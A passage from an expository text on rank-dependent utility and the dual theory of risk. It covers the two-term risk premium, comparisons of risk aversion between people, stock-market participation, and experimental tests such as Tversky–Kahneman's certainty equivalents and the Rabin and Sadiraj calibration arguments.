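Rank-dependent utility becomes the dual theory if U(x) = x. If h(p) = p, each weight is pᵢ and V is expected utility. V is measured in units of utility, so the certainty equivalent is the amount c for which U(c) = V(X). A 50/50 gamble on 0 or 100 is worth 25 to someone with U(x) = √x and h(p) = p, and also to someone with U(x) = x and h(p) = 2p − p². Someone with both U(x) = √x and h(p) = 2p − p² gives the 100 a weight of ¼, so V is ¼ × 10 = 2.5 and the certainty equivalent is 2.5² = 6.25.

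Quiggin (1982) introduced the theory in *A theory of anticipated utility*. Psychologists had been transforming probabilities since the 1940s, but they transformed the probability of each outcome separately, which can lead to choosing a gamble that always pays less than a sure alternative. Suppose someone gives every 10% chance a weight of 0.18. The weights on a gamble with ten equally likely payoffs of 99.0, 99.1 and so on up to 99.9 then add up to 1.8, so she values it at about 179 and chooses it over a sure 100. Quiggin avoided this by transforming cumulative probabilities, so that the weights always add up to 1.

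Quiggin's original axioms also forced h(½) to equal ½, so everyone would value coin flips as under expected utility. Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, settled some mathematical questions about his analysis with a small change to the axioms. Later versions of the theory dropped the restriction on h(½).

Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, showed how to measure U without knowing h. Suppose a person is indifferent between a coin flip for 200 or 25 and one for 150 or 31.7, and also between a coin flip for 200 or 31.7 and one for 150 or 39.2. The worse outcome has the same weight, h(½), in all four gambles. In both comparisons, the gain in utility on the worse outcome offsets the same loss on the better one, which falls from 200 to 150. U therefore rises by as much from 25 to 31.7 as from 31.7 to 39.2, whatever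 h(½) is. Wakker finds the theory attractive because utility can describe how much a person values money, as it does when no risk is involved, while h describes her attitude to chance.

### The premium with two terms

The Arrow–Pratt formula requires small payoffs, and the dual formula requires a small probability of facing the risk. Rank-dependent utility transforms both payoffs and probabilities, so Eeckhoudt and Laeven use risks that meet both conditions.

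As for the dual premium, take a person's middle outcome, here a wealth of w, which occupies the positions from p₀ − Pr/2 to p₀ + Pr/2. Add to it a zero-mean risk that has payoffs xᵢ and does not change the ranking of her other outcomes. Let qᵢ be the weight on xᵢ divided by the weight on the whole band, so that the qᵢ add up to 1. The premium κ, which she again gives up only in the middle outcome, solves

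U(w − κ) = Σ qᵢ U(w + xᵢ).

This is the equation for the Arrow–Pratt premium with qᵢ in place of the probabilities. Expanding both sides around w gives

−κ U′(w) ≈ U′(w) × Σ qᵢxᵢ + ½ U″(w) × Σ qᵢxᵢ².

Under expected utility the first sum is zero, because the risk has mean zero. Here it is minus the dual premium, which is approximately ½ × Pr × M × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)), where M is the maxiance of the risk once she faces it. In a narrow band the qᵢ are close to the probabilities, so the second sum is close to the variance. Dividing by −U′(w) gives

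κ ≈ ½ × Var × (−U″(w)/U′(w)) + ½ × Pr × M × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)).

Eeckhoudt and Laeven write the same formula with the unconditional variance m₂ = Pr × Var and the unconditional maxiance m̄ = Pr² × M:

κ ≈ m₂/(2Pr) × (−U″(w)/U′(w)) + m̄/(2Pr) × (−h″(p₀)/h′(p₀)).

Take U(x) = √x, h(p) = 2p − p², w = 100 and p₀ = 0.5, with payoffs of +10 and −10 that each have probability 0.05. The Arrow–Pratt index is 1/(2w) = 0.005 and the dual local index is 2. The unconditional variance is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the unconditional maxiance is 0.1² × 5 = 0.05. The two terms are

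10/0.2 × 0.005 = 0.25 and 0.05/0.2 × 2 = 0.5,

which add up to 0.75. For the exact premium, the loss has 52.5% of the band's weight and the gain 47.5%, so

√(100 − κ) = 0.525 × √90 + 0.475 × √110,

and κ is 0.750 to three decimal places.

The probability premium is also a sum of two terms. For a risk of ±e with probability ε each, Eeckhoudt and Laeven obtain

½ε² × (−h″/h′) + ½eε × (−U″/U′),

which is ε/e times the risk premium. In the example it is 0.00375, so moving 0.375 percentage points of probability from the loss to the gain would make her accept the risk.

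### What each term contributes

For the same risk of ±e, the risk premium is

κ ≈ ½e² × (−U″/U′) + ½eε × (−h″/h′).

The relative size of the two terms depends on the ratio of e to ε. If the stake shrinks with the probability fixed, the dual term dominates, which is the first-order risk aversion that Segal and Spivak described. If the probability shrinks with the stake fixed, only the Arrow–Pratt term remains. The premium of 0.75 alone is not enough to determine how much comes from each term, but a premium at a second stake is, because κ/e is a straight line in e. Its slope is half the Arrow–Pratt index, and its intercept is ½ε times the dual index.

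An analyst who assumes expected utility attributes the whole 0.75 to U and infers an Arrow–Pratt index of 0.015, three times the true one. Another analyst assumes the dual theory and infers a dual index of 3 instead of 2. The table shows their predictions for other risks at the same wealth and position.

| Stake e | Total probability Pr | True premium | Predicted with U only | Predicted with h only |
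|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.0075 | 0.075 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 6.16 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

Without the dual term, the premium is one seventh of what it should be for small stakes and about twice what it should be for large stakes. Without the Arrow–Pratt term, the errors are in the opposite direction. The dual theory also leaves out the effect of wealth. At a wealth of 10,000, the Arrow–Pratt term falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, so the same person would give up about 0.50 instead of 0.75.

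### Avoiding spreads among bad outcomes and seeking them among good ones

The Arrow–Pratt term is positive wherever U is concave, but the dual term takes the sign of −h″(p₀), which can vary with p₀. For example, when f is Prelec's function with α = 0.65, the weight on a prize rises by 0.130 when the chance of winning goes from 0 to 5%, by 0.034 from 20% to 25%, and by 0.135 from 95% to 100%. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, call this property bounded subadditivity, meaning that a step in probability has more impact when it makes something possible or certain than when it makes it somewhat more likely. They showed that it is equivalent to two conditions on choices, neither of which depends on U.

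Eeckhoudt and Laeven illustrate their formula with this function and U(x) = √x. For a wealth of 100 and a risk of ±10 with probability 0.05 each, the premium is:

| Position p₀ | Arrow–Pratt term | Dual term | Sum | Exact premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.91 | −0.66 | −0.73 |

She would give up 1.34 to avoid the risk if it lies among her worst outcomes, but if it lies among her best, she would keep it unless the middle outcome paid at least 100.73. Her wealth in the middle outcome is 100 in all three rows, so an expected-utility maximiser with the same U would pay 0.25 to avoid the risk in each row.

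In the dual theory, she starts to like the risk at the 63rd percentile. The curvature of U moves this point to about the 79th, where the dual term is just large enough to cancel the 0.25. For a smaller stake with the same probability, the point moves back towards the 63rd, because the Arrow–Pratt term shrinks faster than the dual term.

### Comparing two people

Pratt's theorem also carries over to rank-dependent utility, with a condition on each index. For two people with smooth U and h, Eeckhoudt and Laeven prove that the second person's premium κ is at least as high as the first's at every w and p₀, for every stake e and probability ε, exactly when

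- her Arrow–Pratt index is at least as high as the first person's at every wealth level, and
- her dual local index is at least as high at every position.

The risks can be large, as long as they leave the ranking of the other outcomes unchanged. The same condition is equivalent to a probability premium that is at least as high for all these risks.

To see why the condition is sufficient, let q be the share of the band's weight that falls on the loss. Differentiating the equation for κ with respect to the stake gives

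dκ/de = [q U′(w − e) − (1 − q) U′(w + e)] / U′(w − κ).

A higher dual index raises q. A higher Arrow–Pratt index raises U′(w − e) and lowers U′(w + e), both relative to U′(w − κ). So whenever the two people's premia are equal, the premium of the person with the higher indices rises at least as fast with the stake. Since both premia start from zero, hers is never smaller than the other's.

Conversely, if her dual index is lower at some position, we can choose a spread there with a stake so small relative to ε that the dual term outweighs the Arrow–Pratt term, and she pays less. If her Arrow–Pratt index is lower at some wealth level, a risk with a small enough ε has the same effect. So a higher value of one index cannot make up for a lower value of the other across all risks.

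If the first person is risk-neutral, both her indices are zero, and the theorem reduces to the statement about one person that the premium is never negative if and only if U and h are both concave. This agrees with the condition for strong risk aversion in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* (Chew, Karni and Safra, 1987).

The theorem leaves many pairs of people unranked, including pairs whose indices cross and pairs in which one person is more risk averse by one index and the other person by the other. For example, suppose the first person has U(x) = x and h(p) = 2p − p², and the second has U(x) = √x and h(p) = p. Both have a wealth of 100 and face a risk of ±10 around the median. If the two outcomes have a total probability of 10%, the first person gives up 0.5 and the second 0.25. If the total is 1%, the first gives up 0.05 and the second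 still 0.25. They give up about the same when it is 5%.

Two people with the same U and inverse-S weighting functions are usually unranked as well. With Prelec's function, the dual index at the tenth percentile is 4.2 when α = 0.65 and 2.4 when α = 0.8. At the ninetieth percentile, it is −3.6 and −2.4. The person with α = 0.65 is more averse to spreads among bad outcomes and keener on them among good ones, so neither person is more risk-averse overall. Tversky and Wakker compare such people by how far their weighting functions depart from expected utility. Wakker also gives conditions for comparing two people's utility functions when their weighting functions differ, and for comparing their weighting functions when their utility functions differ. These comparisons can rank each component, but they don't determine who would pay more for a particular risk when one person has the more risk-averse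 utility function and the other has the more risk-averse weighting function.

### Staying out of the stock market

Eeckhoudt and Laeven apply the theory to an investor who divides her wealth between a safe asset that returns nothing and a risky asset. Each dollar in the risky asset loses R₀ with probability p₀ and gains R₁ otherwise. If she puts in a dollars, the value of her portfolio is

h(p₀) U(w − aR₀) + (1 − h(p₀)) U(w + aR₁).

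At a = 0, the slope of this expression is

U′(w) × [(1 − h(p₀)) R₁ − h(p₀) R₀].

U enters only through U′(w), which multiplies the gain and the loss alike and so cannot change the sign. She buys some of the asset exactly when

R₁/R₀ > h(p₀)/(1 − h(p₀)).

With even odds and h(½) = 0.75, the gain has to exceed three times the loss before she buys any of the asset. Under expected utility h(½) is ½, so any gain larger than the loss is enough, however concave U is. Once she holds some of the asset, U also affects whether she buys more. The table shows how much three investors, each with a wealth of 100 and unable to borrow, put into an asset that is equally likely to lose 20 cents per dollar or make a gain.

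| Gain per dollar | Expected utility, √x | Rank-dependent, √x and h(½) = 0.75 | Dual theory, h(½) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

Of the three, only the rank-dependent investor holds nothing at first and then buys in gradually as the gain rises.

Because of the kink at certainty, the rank-dependent investor does not sell the asset short either, unless its loss exceeds three times its gain. The weight on the outcome in which the asset rises jumps from ¼ to ¾ when she sells it short. Wakker considers such jumps the main weakness of rank-dependent utility. A payoff can change a great deal without affecting the weights, but the weights change suddenly when its rank among the payoffs changes. He regards this as ad hoc and at best an approximation of how people decide.

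The dual local index matters when the asset changes slightly. Suppose the gain is exactly 0.60, so that the investor is on the point of buying. Now suppose probability ε moves from each outcome to the return halfway between them, 0.20, which then has probability 2ε. The mean is unchanged, so if she dislikes mean-preserving spreads, she now wants to buy the asset. Eeckhoudt and Laeven ask how far the middle return has to fall to keep her out. It has to fall by the dual premium for a risk of ±(R₀ + R₁)/2, with no Arrow–Pratt term. For h(p) = 2p − p² and ε = 0.05, the premium is 0.02, so she stays out if the middle return is 0.18 or less.

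With Prelec's function and α = 0.65, the decision to buy depends on whether the rare outcome is good or bad:

- An asset that gains 10 cents per dollar with probability 90% and loses 50 cents otherwise has a mean return of 4%, but she does not buy it, because the rare loss has a weight of 0.21.
- An asset that loses 10 cents with probability 90% and gains 60 cents otherwise has a mean return of −3%, but she buys some, because the rare gain has a weight of 0.18.

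Some households invest in a similar way. *Household Portfolio Diversification*, which uses the American Survey of Consumer Finances, reports that some households with substantial savings own no shares, and that many others combine well-diversified funds with a few individual stocks. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2018) measured people's probability weighting directly and compared it with their portfolios. People with more pronounced inverse-S weighting were more likely to avoid shares altogether or to hold individual ones, and the shares they held were more often of the lottery type. These are associations, and people with stronger and weaker weighting may differ in other ways, although the study's evidence suggests that their answers reflected preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability.

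The threshold of three depends on the investor having no other risk. Suppose her income is also uncertain, so that her wealth without the asset is 80 or 120 with equal probability, independently of the asset's return. A small holding splits each level into two nearby outcomes. With h(p) = 2p − p², the four outcomes have weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from worst to best. The two in which the asset falls have a total weight of 10/16, so if U is linear, she buys the asset if its gain exceeds 5/3 of its loss.

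With ten equally likely and well-separated income levels, the threshold drops to about 1.1, and with more levels it approaches 1, its value under expected utility. U now affects the threshold, because U′ differs between income levels. With U(x) = √x, the threshold for the two income levels is 1.62 instead of 1.67. Since most households have uncertain incomes, probability weighting explains less of why they stay out of the stock market than the example with certain wealth suggests.

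## Experimental evidence on the dual theory

The dual theory claims that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they receive, and that they weight cumulative probabilities by a function f. An experiment can reject the theory even if only one of these claims is wrong. Comparing the theory with rank-dependent utility, which keeps the weighting function but lets the value of an extra dollar vary, helps show which claim is wrong.

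### Fitting rival theories to the same choices

In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (*Econometrica*, 1994), Harless and Camerer compared theories of choice under risk using several thousand choices from 23 data sets. For each theory, they estimated how many subjects held each pattern of preferences that it allows. They assumed that everyone picks the less preferred option with the same probability in every choice, and they penalised theories that allow many patterns. Four theories offered the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity: mixed fanning (in which risk aversion first rises and then falls as gambles improve), prospect theory, expected utility and expected value. The dual theory was not among them. Expected value is the dual theory with f(p) = p, so allowing other forms of f while keeping utility linear in money did not improve the fit enough to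 justify the additional patterns.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, fitted each theory to each subject separately. Their 80 subjects made the same 100 choices between two gambles on two occasions, several days apart. Hey and Orme added random noise to the difference in value between the gambles, so mistakes are more likely when the gambles are almost equally good. To compare theories, they subtracted one point from the log-likelihood for each estimated parameter. For many subjects, several generalisations did not clearly improve on expected utility. According to Guriev, both articles showed the dual theory performing badly, even compared with expected utility.

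Such a ranking also depends on how researchers model mistakes. In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) fitted nine models of preference, though not the dual theory, to Hey and Orme's data, modelling errors either as having a constant probability or as random noise. Each approach fitted many subjects better than the other did. Rank-dependent utility with an inverse-S weighting function and a constant probability of error did particularly well. In *Comparing Theories*, Hey (1999) argued that the choice between pooled and individual fitting should depend on what one wants to predict, and he called the assumption that all subjects have identical tastes "manifestly absurd".

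*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) reports a later experiment that compared the dual theory with four rivals. Each of 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students made 100 choices and was paid for one drawn at random. The undergraduates could win up to $70 and the MBA students up to $750. Rank-dependent utility described a majority of the subjects and expected utility described almost all the others, with "virtually no support" for the dual theory. This is the clearest evidence against the dual theory's linearity in money, because rank-dependent utility differs from it only in allowing U to curve.

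Paying subjects for one randomly selected choice is a questionable way to test the dual theory. Someone with f(p) = p/(2 − p) prefers a sure 30 to an 80% chance of 40. But if this is one of four choices and the others pay nothing, she faces a 25% chance of 30 or a 20% chance of 40, and she picks the second, as in the Allais problem. Most experimenters avoid this problem by assuming that people consider each choice in isolation. In some sessions of *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2012) instead paid for every choice and correlated the payoffs. Since the dual theory values of comonotonic gambles add up, a person who follows the theory can then make each choice separately.

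### Is an extra dollar always worth the same?

Under the dual theory, multiplying a gamble's prize by four multiplies the gamble's certainty equivalent by four. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured certainty equivalents for 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. The table shows the median certainty equivalent as a percentage of the prize, for gambles that otherwise pay nothing.

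| Chance of the prize | Prize $50 | Prize $100 | Prize $200 | Prize $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | | | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 18% | | 10% | |
| 50% | 42% | 36% | 38% | |
| 90% | 74% | | 66% | |
| 99% | | | 94% | 94% |

Under the dual theory, the percentages should be the same across each row. In the data they fall somewhat as the prize grows, most clearly at low probabilities, but Tversky and Kahneman considered proportionality a good approximation. Proportionality does not establish that utility is linear in money, because a power function such as U(x) = x^0.88, whose exponent is the median they estimated, implies it too.

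Adding a sure amount to every payoff is a better test, since only a linear U passes both tests. The next table shows the median certainty equivalent minus the smaller payoff for gambles whose two payoffs were 100 apart.

| Chance of the larger payoff | $0 or $100 | $50 or $150 | $100 or $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| 25% | 25 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 36 | 36 | 41 |
| 75% | 52 | 52 | 62 |
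| 95% | 78 | 78 | 78 |

These results fit the dual theory well. Adding $50 barely changes the values, and adding $100 raises them by at most $10. However, the values are medians from a small group, and the same person's answers to the same gamble on different days had an average correlation of only 0.55.

The dual theory fails when adding the same amount to every payoff turns losses into gains. Subjects compared a coin flip that lost $50 or won $150 with one that lost $125 or won x. The median x that made the two equally good was $301. With $150 added to every payoff, the gambles became $100 or $300 and $25 or x, so the theory predicts that x rises by $150 to $451. The median answer was $401. In a second pair of problems, the theory predicts $182 and the median answer was $149. If utility is linear in money, the answers that involve losses imply that f(½) is about ⅓, while those without losses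 imply 0.43 and 0.51. A smooth utility function U over total wealth would not explain the difference, because $150 hardly changes anyone's wealth. People seem to judge gains and losses from a reference point, which the dual theory lacks.

Much larger changes in stakes produce larger changes in behaviour. John Conlisk ran a version of Allais's problem with real prizes of $5 and $25 instead of 1 million and 5 million. Harrison and Swarthout report that 26 of 27 people took the riskier option in one of the two choices, and 24 of 26 did so in the other. The dual theory predicts the same choice at both scales, yet many people take the sure million. Different people answered the two versions, and the millions were hypothetical, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

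### The shape of the weighting function

If money is linear, each percentage in the table of scaled prizes is an estimate of f. A 1% chance is worth 3% to 5% of the prize, and a 90% chance is worth only 66% to 74%. Tversky and Kahneman summarised this inverse-S shape with

f(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

and estimated a median γ of 0.61 for gains, allowing for the curvature of U. This function gives f(0.01) = 0.055, f(0.5) = 0.42 and f(0.99) = 0.91.

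Like Prelec's function, this one makes the dual local index positive among the worst outcomes and negative among the best, because f is convex at high probabilities of winning and concave at low ones. For γ = 0.61 the index is 6.5 at the tenth percentile, 0.5 at the median and −5.6 at the ninetieth. It changes sign at about the 57th percentile, which corresponds to the inflection point of f at a probability of winning of 0.43. The function crosses the diagonal at a lower probability, 0.34.

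These estimates contradict strong risk aversion, under which the index cannot be negative. The raw choices also contradict it. For gains with a probability of 10% or less, 78% of choices were risk-seeking, and for gains with a probability of 50% or more, 88% were risk-averse.

Tversky and Kahneman found that all 25 subjects gave a weight below one half to an even chance of a gain and also to an even chance of a loss. Under their median estimates, the worse half of outcomes has a weight of 0.58 when the payoffs are gains and 0.45 when they are losses. The dual theory and rank-dependent utility use the same function h for gains and losses, so neither can produce both weights.

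Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, found an inverse-S-shaped probability weighting function in a wide range of studies that used different formulas. In one of them, by Pamela Lattimore, Joanna Baker and Ann Witte, expected utility was the best model for only about 20% of subjects. Gonzalez and Wu used a weighting function with two parameters, one mainly for curvature and one mainly for height, which can better describe differences between individuals.

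Other results in Starmer's survey count against every theory in this family. Tversky and Kahneman offered 88 people two gambles, one of which was plainly at least as good as the other in every event, and all 88 chose it. When a change in the description disguised this, 58% of subjects chose the worse gamble. People also give an outcome more weight when a description divides it into two events with the same total probability. In the dual theory, a gamble's value depends only on its distribution, so the description should make no difference.

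### Testing rank dependence itself

One can test the weighting of ranked outcomes without estimating either f or U. In an experiment by Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, 84 students chose between gambles that depended on a card drawn from a deck of 100. In one set of choices the payoffs were:

| Cards | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–55 | common amount | common amount |
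| 56–80 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| 81–100 | $7.00 | $9.00 |

The common amount was $0.50, $3.50, $6.50 or $9.50. Under expected utility it cancels, so changing it should not change anyone's choice. Rank-dependent theories, including the dual theory, allow choices to change only if the common amount's rank among the outcomes changes. It is the worst outcome at both $0.50 and $3.50, but at $6.50 it exceeds the payoff on cards 56–80.

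Suppose a person has linear utility and f with γ = 0.61. While the common amount is the worst outcome, the riskier gamble's extra $2 on cards 81–100 has a weight of 0.26, and the $1.50 it gives up on cards 56–80 has a weight of 0.13, so she chooses it. When the common amount is $6.50, cards 56–80 become the worst outcome and their weight rises to 0.43. The weighted loss is then 0.65 and the weighted gain 0.52, so she switches to the safer gamble.

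Wakker and colleagues expected people to change their choices less often when the ranking of outcomes stayed the same. This happened in choices like Allais's but not in general, and comonotonic independence described behaviour no better than the full independence axiom. However, subjects who faced the same pair twice made the same choice only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. If every choice has the same chance of error, this corresponds to an error in about one choice in five, and that much noise would make a moderate effect of rank hard to detect.

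The result agrees with another finding by Camerer and Harless, that expected utility fits well when the two gambles have the same possible payoffs and poorly when they do not. Starmer likewise reports that violations are most common when an outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible, although in 1996 George Wu and Richard Gonzalez found significant violations away from these extremes. An inverse-S function is steep at the ends and fairly straight in the middle, so people who use one would often behave like expected-utility maximisers when no probability is extreme.

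### Small bets and absurd consequences

Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that expected utility cannot give a sensible account of both small and large bets. Suppose a person with a concave U refuses a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, whatever her wealth. At a wealth of $125, her refusal means that

U(235) − U(125) ≤ U(125) − U(25).

By concavity, the left side is at least 110 × U′(235) and the right side is at most 100 × U′(25), so an extra dollar at a wealth of $235 is worth at most 10/11 of what it is worth at $25. Her refusal at $335 implies at least the same proportional fall over the next $210, and so on. After 115 steps, at a wealth of $24,175, an extra dollar is worth less than 0.00002 of what it was worth at $25. Cox and colleagues calculate that such a person would prefer a sure $3,000 to a coin flip for $125 or $3.2 million.

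The dual theory avoids this conclusion. Refusing the small bet requires only f(½) ≤ 100/210, or about 0.476, and the person then refuses it at every level of wealth. With f(½) = 0.476, she would choose a coin flip between $125 and any amount above about $6,160 over the sure $3,000.

Cox and colleagues tested whether people refuse coin-flip bets at many levels of money. Subjects chose between a sure amount x and a coin flip that paid either more or less than x, for six values of x.

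| Experiment | Subjects | Coin flip around x | Range of x | Estimated share who always prefer x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta | 40 | +90 or −50 | 50 to 5,000 rupees | 82% |
| Calcutta | 30 | +30 or −20 | 100 to 6,000 rupees | 43% |
| Magdeburg | 41 | +110 or −100 | 3,000 to 110,000 euros | 54% |

The bets in Calcutta were substantial, since 50 rupees was a full day's pay for the students. The euros were contingent payments under a scheme that involved a casino. In the dual theory, a person who always prefers a sure x to an even chance of x + 90 or x − 50 has f(½) ≤ 50/140 = 0.36. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which gives the same figure. The estimates are less informative than they look because the basic model sorts everyone into people who always prefer x and people who always prefer the gamble, and treats any other sequence of choices as error.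 It has no category for someone who becomes more willing to gamble as x rises. Adding a few more sequences changed the estimates little.

The argument also applies to rank-dependent utility if the weighting function alone does not explain the refusals. With f(½) = 0.42, the weighted loss in the +110 or −100 flip exceeds the weighted gain, so even a linear U explains the refusal. In the +90 or −50 flip, the weighted gain is larger, 37.8 against 29, and only a sharply curved U can explain refusals at every x. In defence of prospect theory, Wakker replied that people may shift their reference point to the sure amount. They then see a gain of 90 or a loss of 50 in every choice, so the argument can no longer link one level of x to the next.

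### The counterpart in probabilities

Vjollca Sadiraj constructed a similar chain that holds the payoffs fixed and varies their probabilities. It leads to absurd conclusions for the dual theory instead. In the version that Cox and colleagues use, a person chooses between two gambles:

- A pays $30 with probability p, and otherwise nothing.
- B pays $30 with probability p − 0.05, $10 with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

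Suppose she prefers B for p = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. Under expected utility, with U(0) = 0, the probability p cancels and B is better whenever U(30) ≤ 2 × U(10). A person with U(x) = √x therefore makes all 19 choices this way, and no strange behaviour follows. In the dual theory, preferring B means that

30 f(p − 0.05) + 10 × [f(p + 0.05) − f(p − 0.05)] ≥ 30 f(p),

which simplifies to

f(p + 0.05) − f(p) ≥ 2 × [f(p) − f(p − 0.05)].

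Each step of five percentage points must raise f by at least twice as much as the step before it. Each of the ten steps above p = ½ therefore raises f by at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much as the step ten places earlier, so f(½) is at most 1/1,025. This person values an even chance of $3 million at no more than about $2,927, and so would prefer a sure $3,000.

Because f′ doubles every 0.05, the dual local index is about ln 2/0.05 = 13.9 at every position. This is far above the fitted values, which have the opposite sign among the best outcomes. Someone with linear utility and γ = 0.61 would choose B only at p = 0.95 and A in the other 18 choices. The paradox therefore affects a dual-theory person only if she dislikes narrow spreads almost equally at all positions, and the inverse-S shape suggests that most people do not.

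Cox and colleagues point out that an inverse-S function does not remove the problem if the person still chooses B wherever her f is convex. If f is convex above ⅓, these choices imply that f is at least 64 times as steep at 0.95 as at 0.35. A slightly curved U does not remove the problem either. With U(x) = x^0.88, a person who chose B all 19 times would still prefer a sure $3,000 to an even chance of about $777,000.

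Wakker's reply to Rabin does not work here, because the payoffs are the same in every choice, so a shift of the reference point cannot break the chain. Cox and colleagues conclude that a theory can avoid both arguments if it is linear in probabilities and has a variable reference point, as a suitable reading of Harry Markowitz's 1952 model does. However, such a theory cannot produce Allais's reversals without shifts in the reference point.

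### Measuring the dual local index

None of these experiments measured the dual local index directly. Researchers estimated f, usually with a formula that has one or two parameters, and the index can be calculated from the formula's first and second derivatives. The index depends heavily on which formula is used. Prelec's function with α = 0.65 and Tversky and Kahneman's with γ = 0.61 never differ by more than about eight percentage points, but at the tenth percentile their indices are 4.2 and 6.5.

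Estimating the index from separate measurements of f, without assuming a formula for f, is harder still. Tversky and Kahneman's function equals 0.3952, 0.4206 and 0.4467 at probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, which gives an index of about 0.5 at the median. Measuring the middle value one percentage point too high would change the estimate to −15.

Sadiraj's choices suggest a more direct method, because B replaces part of A's spread with a middle outcome, as in the definition of the dual premium. An experimenter could vary the $10 until the person was indifferent between A and B. For a person with linear utility, the difference between $15 and that amount, divided by 15, is the dual premium ρ, and dividing ρ by 0.025 gives the index approximately. Such a person with γ = 0.61 would be indifferent at $12.48 when the spread lies around the tenth percentile, $14.81 around the median and $17.21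 around the ninetieth. The 19-cent difference from $15 at the median would be hard to detect in people who reverse a third of their choices, but the differences of more than $2 near the ends should be measurable.
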